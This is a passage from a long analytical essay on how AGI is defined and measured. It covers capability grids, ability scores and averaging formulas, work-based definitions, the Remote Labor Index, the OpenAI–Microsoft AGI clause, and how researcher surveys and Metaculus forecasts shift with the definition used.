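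Of the four hardest tasks, translating proofs looks closest to being achieved, since Claude has already written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the bet requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and proving one theorem doesn't show that AI can do that. The mathematical results of 2026 might also persuade the judges that AI can make Nobel-calibre discoveries, if they count mathematics as science and decide that people contributed little enough to the results. In an early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

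### Levels of AGI

A list of tests treats AGI as something a system either has or lacks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead place systems in a grid that separates performance from generality (*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, 2023).

The grid has six levels of performance, starting with "No AI" at Level 0. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. At each level, a system is narrow if it handles a clearly defined set of tasks and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

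On this grid, the chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only emerging. Morris and colleagues say that even a Level 5 self-driving car would probably be an exceptional or superhuman narrow AI. They don't require an AGI to do physical tasks, so "Truck AGI" would not be AGI by their definition, however well it drove.

The grid also shows why people arguing about AGI often have different levels in mind. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best fits many existing definitions. But they match OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher.

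"Competent" is a demanding level. A system's overall level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and on each task it is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For an English writing task, the sample includes only people fluent in English, and by the same logic, a tax question would need a sample of people who know tax law. No individual matches the median practitioner in most skilled fields, so a Competent AGI would have a wider range of skills than any human.

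Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), add levels of generality to this scheme's levels of performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. This would help classify a system that can write, program and do mathematics but can't interpret a photograph, which is clearly more general than a chess program but not an AGI.

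*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that no system with finite resources could be strong at such a vast set of tasks, and that nobody could finish the testing. Morris and colleagues already allow for part of this by requiring only most of the tasks. They also propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They would treat a system's remaining failures as too unusual to matter in practice once it passes nearly everything the testers can think of.

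But they don't provide the benchmark, and they hesitate to fix the share of tasks a system must pass, suggesting only that it will be very high and probably not 100%. The scheme gives people who disagree about AGI a useful vocabulary, but it isn't yet an operational definition, because two observers could put the same system at different levels.

### Ten abilities and one score

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors tried to supply the missing test in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. They adapted their list of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many mental tests and analysing which results rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. Each ability counts for a tenth of an AI's total score,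 and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
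| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability contains several narrower ones. To test long-term memory storage, for example, an examiner might ask a model about a film they showed it the previous weekend. GPT-5 got no points for this ability or for avoiding made-up facts, which is part of retrieving memories. A third of its 30-point improvement over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero.

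These scores are now more than a year old. In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The rise from 27% to 57% is a poor guide to how current models would score, because the scores for some abilities can't go any higher. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so solving the Navier–Stokes problem would not have raised its score. Any further gains have to come mostly from memory, perception and speed.

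The score also doesn't cover physical ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the underlying taxonomy has 16 broad abilities and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. An AI could therefore score 100% without being able to drive or wash dishes.

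### How the formula changes the answer

GPT-5's total depends on the decision to add the ten scores. This is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one very low score greatly reduces the result. A minimum counts only the lowest score. The table applies all three to invented systems with ten abilities.

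| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in nine abilities, 0% in memory | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% in nine abilities, 10% in memory | 82% | 72% | 10% |
| 50% in all ten abilities | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The system with no memory looks close to AGI by the arithmetic mean and as far from it as possible by the other two. If its memory improves from 0% to 10%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, while the geometric mean rises from 0% to 72%. A forecaster who tracked only the geometric mean would see no progress for years and then a sudden jump, although the system had changed very little.

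Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it can make a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. He compares a mind to a machine that can work no better than its weakest part. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(*p*) = ((s₁^*p* + s₂^*p* + … + sₙ^*p*) / n)^(1/*p*)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, weak abilities count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* goes to minus infinity. Fourati averages the results for every *p* between −1 and 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

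Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Any zero among the scores would make this mean zero, so the calculation replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. With a thousandth instead, GPT-5 would score about 31%, and with a hundredth about 39%. Nobody can measure an AI's memory finely enough to choose between these replacement values, so the 16% is almost uninformative about GPT-5.

Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason to expect percentages on two different tests to match, and if the puzzles had been harder, the same argument would have supported an even stricter formula.

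More basically, strict formulas can give people absurd scores. A deaf person would score zero for auditory processing and therefore zero overall under a geometric mean, although nobody would doubt their general intelligence. The problem gets worse as the abilities get narrower, since many well-educated adults can't keep a beat, for example. When Fourati applied a geometric mean within auditory processing, GPT-5's score fell from about 60% to almost nothing, partly because it got no points for rhythm, even though it got full marks for recognising speech.

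Still, Fourati is right that an AI that can't retain anything new lacks an ability most jobs require, and good spelling doesn't make up for it. The disagreement is about which abilities are essential. A forecaster could set a minimum score for the essential abilities and average the rest, but would have to defend that choice for each ability.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes the strict approach. It scores a system by its worst result within each family of tests and requires that score to reach a threshold in every family. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the arithmetic mean but acknowledge that it can mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory, which they say would have a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

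Burnell and colleagues go further and propose a profile without a single total. They suggest that a system above the human median in all ten of their faculties would match at least half of the people tested. But most people wouldn't reach this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but it is surely well below half.

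### Who chooses the weights?

Even equal weights depend on a choice about how to divide the mind into abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities, so together these count for twice as much as mathematics. If they had merged the two, averaged their scores, and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of the score to cognitive abilities and half to sensing and movement, so an AI with a perfect mind and no body would get 50% on that scale but 100% on Hendrycks's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the result is less objective than the theory behind it. Established psychology fixes the list of abilities, but researchers still choose the weights, the formula and how to adapt each human test.

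Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. That is a fair answer if people use the score to find weaknesses, but less satisfactory if they use 100% to define AGI. Even then, a perfect score in every ability gives 100% under any weights, so the choice of weights matters most for claims about how close AI is to AGI, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway there.

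### Do human tests work on machines?

Psychologists built these tests for people, and a test that measures memory in a person may measure something else in a machine. Morris and colleagues warn that researchers have to check whether each test suits computers before using it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that a high score shows only skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. A child who solves an unfamiliar puzzle probably reasoned it out, but a model may have trained on thousands like it.

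Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately. They are particularly wary of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A chatbot with no lasting memory can reread an entire conversation before each reply, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. In their view, these tricks make a system look more general than it is and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

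Burnell and colleagues disagree, at least in emphasis. They would count built-in tools as part of the system, and their framework doesn't prescribe how a system gets its results. If an AI reliably remembers last week's meeting because it kept notes, it is hard to see why the notes shouldn't count, since plenty of people also depend on a diary. But the notes have to work as well as memory does. An assistant who had to reread every email since January before answering a question would be very slow and might still miss the point.

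*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects the human standard, arguing that human cognition isn't meaningfully general. People are bad at many things, such as multiplying long numbers in their heads. This is a good reason not to treat human ability as the limit of intelligence, but a weaker reason to drop the comparison, because most people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know when machines will be able to do what people do.

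### Training for the test

Once a test becomes famous, developers have a reason to train for it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes train on questions very similar to those in a benchmark, and they recommend rewording the questions or writing new ones of the same kind. Their definition describes tasks instead of relying on a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can adopt a better test of memory, for example, without changing the definition.

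This flexibility makes the score harder to reproduce. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to grade the same AI and reach their own totals, which others can then accept or reject. Two examiners could disagree about whether a system has reached 95% or 100%, so a forecasting question would need someone to settle it.

Burnell and colleagues would instead keep the test questions private and have an independent organisation check the questions and the results. They would also give the same questions to a large sample of people, because they think earlier efforts, including Hendrycks's, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Much of the test still didn't exist when they published the framework in March 2026. They found large gaps in the available benchmarks for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

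Even a test whose questions stay secret can't measure how useful a system would be. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and that anyone who plans to use an AI for a particular job should test it on that job.

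## Should AGI be defined by the work it can do?

Work-based definitions of AGI depend on which tasks or jobs a machine can do, rather than on its mental faculties. An employer choosing between an accountant and an AI has little use for the AI's working-memory score. These definitions appeal to forecasters because many people who ask about AGI mostly want to know what will happen to jobs, wages and the economy. They also cover whatever a job requires, such as patience or steady hands, without anyone having to list it.

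### Five definitions in their own words

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". The proposal, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, requires AI programs to "be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" and measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of 22 jobs included programmer, paralegal and marriage counsellor, but at least eight were mainly manual, such as dishwasher, roofer's helper and farm worker.

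Nilsson was less clear about what fraction counts as a pass. In the abstract of the same article, quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), he claims only that human-level AI would make it possible to automate "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay".

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Fortune (2025) paraphrased this as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a person. Unlike the charter, the paraphrase leaves out physical work such as driving and cleaning, and it requires AI only to match people, not outperform them.

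Other forecasters deliberately leave out physical work. In a published discussion in 2023, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil compared their estimates of when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Poor robotics can't delay this milestone, because remote workers receive and produce everything through a computer.

The strictest definitions come from a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025), which asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better ..." than people. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on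 a jury.

The survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both milestones, so FAOL could arrive before any employer had replaced a worker. This conflicts with Sarma and colleagues' statement that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability.

The table lists the five definitions roughly from least to most strict.

| Definition | What machines must be able to do | Does it include driving? | Must machines be cheaper than people? |
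|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all remote jobs | 99% of the jobs people do fully remotely | No | Not stated |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not necessarily | No |
| Nilsson's employment test, in full | The jobs people ordinarily do, to an acceptable standard | Yes | No |
| FAOL | Every occupation, better than people | Yes | Yes |
| HLMI | Every task, better than people | Yes | Yes |

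The order is approximate. Anyone who reads the charter as Fortune did could put its definition first, since doing most cognitive work is easier than doing 99% of remote jobs.

### How much work is "most"?

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI that could do every one of them would fall short of "most" work by either measure. Suppose it could also do a tenth of the work in every other job, such as the paperwork. Its share would rise to 51% by wages (46 + 0.1 × 54) but only to 43% by jobs (37 + 0.1 × 63). Whether AI can meet OpenAI's definition without robots may therefore depend on whether work is measured by wages or by jobs. Neither measure counts valuable unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

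Whether a definition counts tasks or occupations also matters. Imagine ten occupations that each consist of ten equally long tasks, and an AI that can do nine of the tasks in each. It can do 90% of the tasks but can't fully take over any of the occupations. An AI that can do every task, however, can presumably do every occupation, so high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should imply full automation of labor (FAOL). Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave FAOL a median date 69 years later than HLMI.

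Driving for a living is an occupation, so Nilsson's test, HLMI and FAOL all include it. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, suggests turning Nilsson's test into a list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each. One of its examples is the written and road tests for an American commercial driving licence. Such exams would make the employment test much easier to run, but a short drive with an examiner is weak evidence of how a machine would handle a winter of night deliveries.

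The remote-job definition leaves out drivers but includes the remote workers who advise Waymo's cars when they get stuck. An AI that took over that job would need the judgment the cars currently lack.

### Better, but not cheaper

Only HLMI and FAOL require machines to be cheaper than human workers, and the survey doesn't specify which workers. An AI that does bookkeeping for $20 an hour is cheaper than a bookkeeper in Zurich but probably not cheaper than one in Manila.

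People could also remain the cheaper choice for some tasks even if machines outperformed them at everything. *Robo Habilis* makes this point using the law of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a robot can produce 10 designs or 20 meals, while a person can produce 1 design or 10 meals. The robot is better at both, but using it to cook means losing one design for every two meals, compared with one for every ten meals when a person cooks. If robots are scarce, their owner does better to use them for design and pay people to cook. Machines would then meet OpenAI's definition, but not FAOL.

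This holds only while robots are scarce. If companies could build as many as they liked, a robot cook might cost less than a person needs to live on. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that technologists generally find such a future plausible in the long run, while economists ignore it.

### AI research and economic growth

AGI can also be defined by the effect it would have, such as automating AI research. That is only one of thousands of occupations, but an AI that could do it might speed up the development of AI that could do the others. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

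OpenAI has also used this milestone to avoid arguing about AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They plan to "define what that means" when they get there, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. For a forecaster, this is worse than a vague definition, because OpenAI can write the test after seeing the result.

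Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Half of the research could mean half of the hours, the experiments or the ideas. If it means hours, researchers who still have to do a share *h* of the work themselves can get through at most 1/*h* times as much as before. Automating 50% of the work therefore at most doubles their output, and automating 90% raises it at most tenfold. A tenfold gain would also require enough computing power to run ten times as many experiments.

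An AI could meet this milestone without being general. AI research consists mostly of programming, mathematics and experiments on computers, so a system could excel at it and still be unable to drive a van or manage a hotel. The milestone is more useful as a warning that AGI may be close than as a definition of it.

The other definition by effect is transformative AI. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Cotra, 2020) quantifies the comparison with the industrial revolution, during which world economic growth rose roughly tenfold, from about 0.1% to about 1% a year. Transformative AI would raise growth tenfold again, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. Growth of 30% a year would double the economy in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

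Under Cotra's definition, software is transformative if it would cause this growth when people used it everywhere it was profitable. So even this definition is partly about capability, and the software would still count as transformative if a country banned it. But nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown under different laws. A forecasting question would have to use actual growth figures, which come out months late and depend on regulation, investment and wars as well as AI. Actual growth is a good measure for someone who wants to know when AI will change daily life, but it could easily miss the arrival of AGI by a decade.

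### The Remote Labor Index

None of these definitions comes with a ready-to-use test. The closest for remote work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The average project took a professional about 29 hours and cost about $630.

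An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass, so an agent gets no credit for a beautiful animation that stops halfway.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

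To see what this increase could mean for a client, suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $60. The client tries the AI first and hires the freelancer if the AI fails. With a 2.5% success rate, the average project costs $665 (80 + 0.975 × 600), so the client would do better to hire the freelancer from the start. At 41.3%, it costs about $432 (80 + 0.587 × 600). The AI becomes worth trying once it succeeds more than about 13% of the time, even though the freelancer would still get most of the projects at that rate. The saving depends on the client being able to recognise bad work, which may be difficult for a client who lacks the freelancer's expertise.

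An AI that passes a project can produce what a client paid for, but it may not be able to replace the person who did the original work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved talking to the client or working in a team, and every project came with a finished brief. In many jobs, finding out what the client wants is a large part of the work. Even a score of 100% would therefore not show that AI could do nearly all remote jobs.

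Running a business tests more of what a worker does. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call AI "AGI", reports that an AI running a small shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months. It fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without thinking. This is only one shop, and many human owners lose money too, but few of the mistakes would have shown up in a test of separate tasks.

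When AI takes over tasks, employers may change a job instead of eliminating it. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who counted fewer notes and spent more time on relationships with customers. The evidence on AI is mixed so far. One set of studies found a 16% fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Another found slightly faster job growth in exposed industries across all ages. Forecasters therefore can't infer how much work AI can do from employment figures alone.

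### "Humans do all of those things"

The forum contributor who coined "Truck AGI" thought no human could pass a test that required doing half of all jobs, and the same objection applies to all five work-based definitions.

Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the employment test was too hard, and he answered them in advance: "After all, humans do all of those things." This is true of humanity as a whole, but no one person is a geographer, a roofer's helper and a marriage counsellor. The test is therefore still too hard if "human-level" means the level of a single human.

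MIRI has a better reply. It admits that the test is a bit "unfair", but suggests that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of the vocational exams if they had a whole lifetime to train for each. An AGI with near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep could presumably do that training in much less time. The forum reader who expected to manage more than half of all jobs after brief training made a similar argument. Both arguments take a person's general ability to be the ability to learn jobs, and people could learn far more jobs than they have time for.

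That seems right, but it only shows that an AGI would pass eventually. A new system might be able to learn any job but not yet have learned to be a paralegal. Adams and colleagues quote a passage in which Nilsson argued for building this kind of "educable" system, which people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. A fairer employment test could pick a job at random, give the AI the same training as a new employee, and measure how well it does after a few months. An ordinary person would pass this test for many jobs, and a human-level AI should too.

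The objection matters more to someone who wants to know when a machine first matches a person, because a test based on half of all jobs would give too late a date. It matters less to someone forecasting the economy. A company could copy an AI that learns as well as a person and teach each copy a different trade, so AI might go fairly quickly from being able to learn any one job to doing half of all jobs.

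### AGI as a contract term

For nearly seven years, a work-based definition of AGI also affected who owned what in the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the AGI condition from that announcement until it ended.

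The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used the charter's definition, but with "a highly autonomous system" in place of "highly autonomous systems". Read literally, the contract required one system that could do most valuable work, while many specialised systems together could meet the charter's definition.

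VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes OpenAI's position that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. OpenAI could therefore have limited Microsoft's rights by announcing that it had reached AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature announcement.

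In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a later agreement from 2023, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit threshold as an addition to the work-based definition, not a replacement for it. The two companies' 2025 and 2026 statements about their partnership don't mention the figure.

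In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) use the profit threshold as an example of how definitions of AGI tend to suit the economic interests of the people trying to build it. They also call the threshold much better defined than the charter's wording. Both points are fair. Profits can be measured, but they are a poor proxy for intelligence. Saudi Aramco has made over $100 billion in a single year by selling oil, and an AGI whose owner gave it away would make nothing. Because the threshold was an extra condition, it couldn't have made a narrow product count as AGI, but it could have delayed the recognition of a real one, which would have suited Microsoft. The broader criticism doesn't fit every work-based definition, though, since Nilsson proposed the employment test ten years before OpenAI existed.

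In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. In the announcement, Microsoft didn't name the panel's members or explain how they would test a system against the definition.

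A joint statement on Microsoft's blog, which Willison dates to 27 February 2026, confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. The trigger was gone by 27 April, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032, but other companies could now get one. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms.

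Neither announcement mentions AGI. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause had ended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed this. Huxiu reports that when a journalist asked him in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft.

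## How far does the expected date move when the definition changes?

OpenAI and Microsoft could remove AGI from their contract, but anyone who forecasts a date for AGI has to define it. The clearest evidence of how much the definition affects the date comes from a survey that gave two definitions to similar respondents at the same time.

### One survey, two dates

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. A random group of 1,714 estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and another 774 estimated the same for every occupation (FAOL).

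Respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Those asked about full automation of labor (FAOL) gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% only by 2116.

To get these dates, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Half of the respondents named a year for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). The other half gave a probability for each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

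The question format alone had a large effect. People asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of arriving put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040. People asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

The survey is better than most of its kind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part, and kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't mainly attract people worried about AI. About 15% responded. The respondents know a lot about AI but aren't necessarily good at forecasting it, and the effect of the question format suggests that many had no firm date in mind.

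### Why the gap is puzzling

HLMI should imply FAOL, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* adds that Katja Grace, who leads the survey, meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation. The questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should also have had similar views about AI.

Respondents have put full automation of labor much later than high-level machine intelligence in every published comparison. The gap was about 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

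Some of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL medians comes from expressing the answers as dates. Between the 10% and 50% points, the probability of HLMI rises by about 2 percentage points a year, but that of FAOL rises by only about half a point. If every respondent's probabilities rose by 5 points, the HLMI median would move two or three years earlier and the FAOL median about ten. This may also explain how the FAOL median could fall by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2116 date also depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, because it is far beyond the 50 years that the fixed-date format usually covered.

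But the answers still conflict when we compare probabilities instead. A straight line between the two published points for FAOL gives it about a 15% chance by 2047, the year HLMI reaches 50%. It makes no sense for the same people to think that machines are over three times as likely to be able to do every task by then as to be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they suggest several. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain why FAOL came out later, but only if respondents were very pessimistic. To bring 50% down to 15%, they would have to think a disruption bad enough to prevent automation by 2047 was about 70% likely.

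Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and instead imagined employers actually replacing everyone. Or they may have associated "occupation" with physical work and "task" with something done on a screen.

I think the questions asked before FAOL are a more likely cause of its later dates than any disruption to science. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. The HLMI question covers the same hard cases, but respondents didn't have to think of them first. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

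The largest group of jobs they named, with 91 answers, was in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

One way to handle the conflict is to treat both questions as being about the same event. Tom Adamczewski of AI Impacts did this in 2024, and the pooled answers gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, though.

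### Trucks, contests and unsolved problems

The same surveys also asked about much narrower milestones, several of which we can now check. If a forecast about a mathematics contest was wrong, disagreement about what "AGI" means can't explain the error.

In the first round, in 2016, 352 researchers answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that their forecasts for full automation averaged a 50% chance within 122 years. According to the abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, they expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027 and at retail work by 2031. They thought AI would take about 34 years, until roughly 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students in North America.

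In 2016, researchers expected AI to master truck driving more than twenty years before the Putnam, but it mastered the Putnam first. In November 2025, about 25 years earlier than forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, in which the best student scored 90.

The truck forecast is probably too early. The American company Aurora started driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but a truck driver also has to handle loading yards, city streets and mountain passes in winter. No company has shown a system that can do all of this, and 2027 is less than a month away.

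Forecasts for research mathematics were even later. In 2023, the median date for solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, in 2050, and the median for proving theorems good enough for the top journals was 22 years away. In December 2024, after another year of rapid progress, more than 1,000 researchers took part in a further round. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median for an unsolved problem had moved later, to about 2054.

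AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 28 years before that median, and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

Hardly anyone else did much better. Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and has argued that AGI could well arrive by 2030, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. In August 2025 he also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but he expected AI to reach only 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

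The truck forecast was too early, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far, so we shouldn't infer that every date in the surveys is decades too late. But the surveys show that researchers can misjudge the order of milestones as well as their dates. A forecast for HLMI or FAOL depends on the slowest milestone, and researchers may be wrong about which one that is.

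### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus's two AGI questions use more concrete tests. The stronger one requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test and a robot to assemble a model car.

Sarma and colleagues note that the median for the stronger question was about 2070 in 2020. Longterm Wiki's saved copies of the question give a median of April 2033 on 26 February 2026 and September 2032 on 15 March. The median therefore moved about 37 years earlier in less than six years.

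The weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), also opened in 2020 with a median decades away, but most of the drop in the median had happened by the end of 2022. Since then the median date has kept moving later. In December 2024 it was 11 December 2026, two years away. It had moved to 16 April 2027 by September 2025 and to 17 October 2027 by October 2025, when it was again two years away.

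Forecasters may have realised how little interest companies have in Montezuma's Revenge. They probably didn't lose confidence in AI, since it improved a great deal over those ten months.

Going by the most recent of these medians, adding a robot and a two-hour interrogation makes the expected date about five years later on Metaculus, while changing "task" to "occupation" makes it 69 years later in the researcher survey. This suggests that much of the 69-year gap reflects how people answered the questions, since a robot that can build a model car is a much bigger addition than a change of noun.

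80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation, criticises Metaculus' stronger definition as both too strict and too loose. Poor robotics could keep AI from meeting it long after AI could do most remote jobs, yet an AI could meet it without being able to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea. Metaculus' forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI, which may make their median dates earlier than those of other well-informed people.

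Thirty-three superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political events) answered a question in 2022 that used the same definition. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, much later than Metaculus' date. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and many forecasters have since shortened their timelines.

### A panel on taxis and theorems

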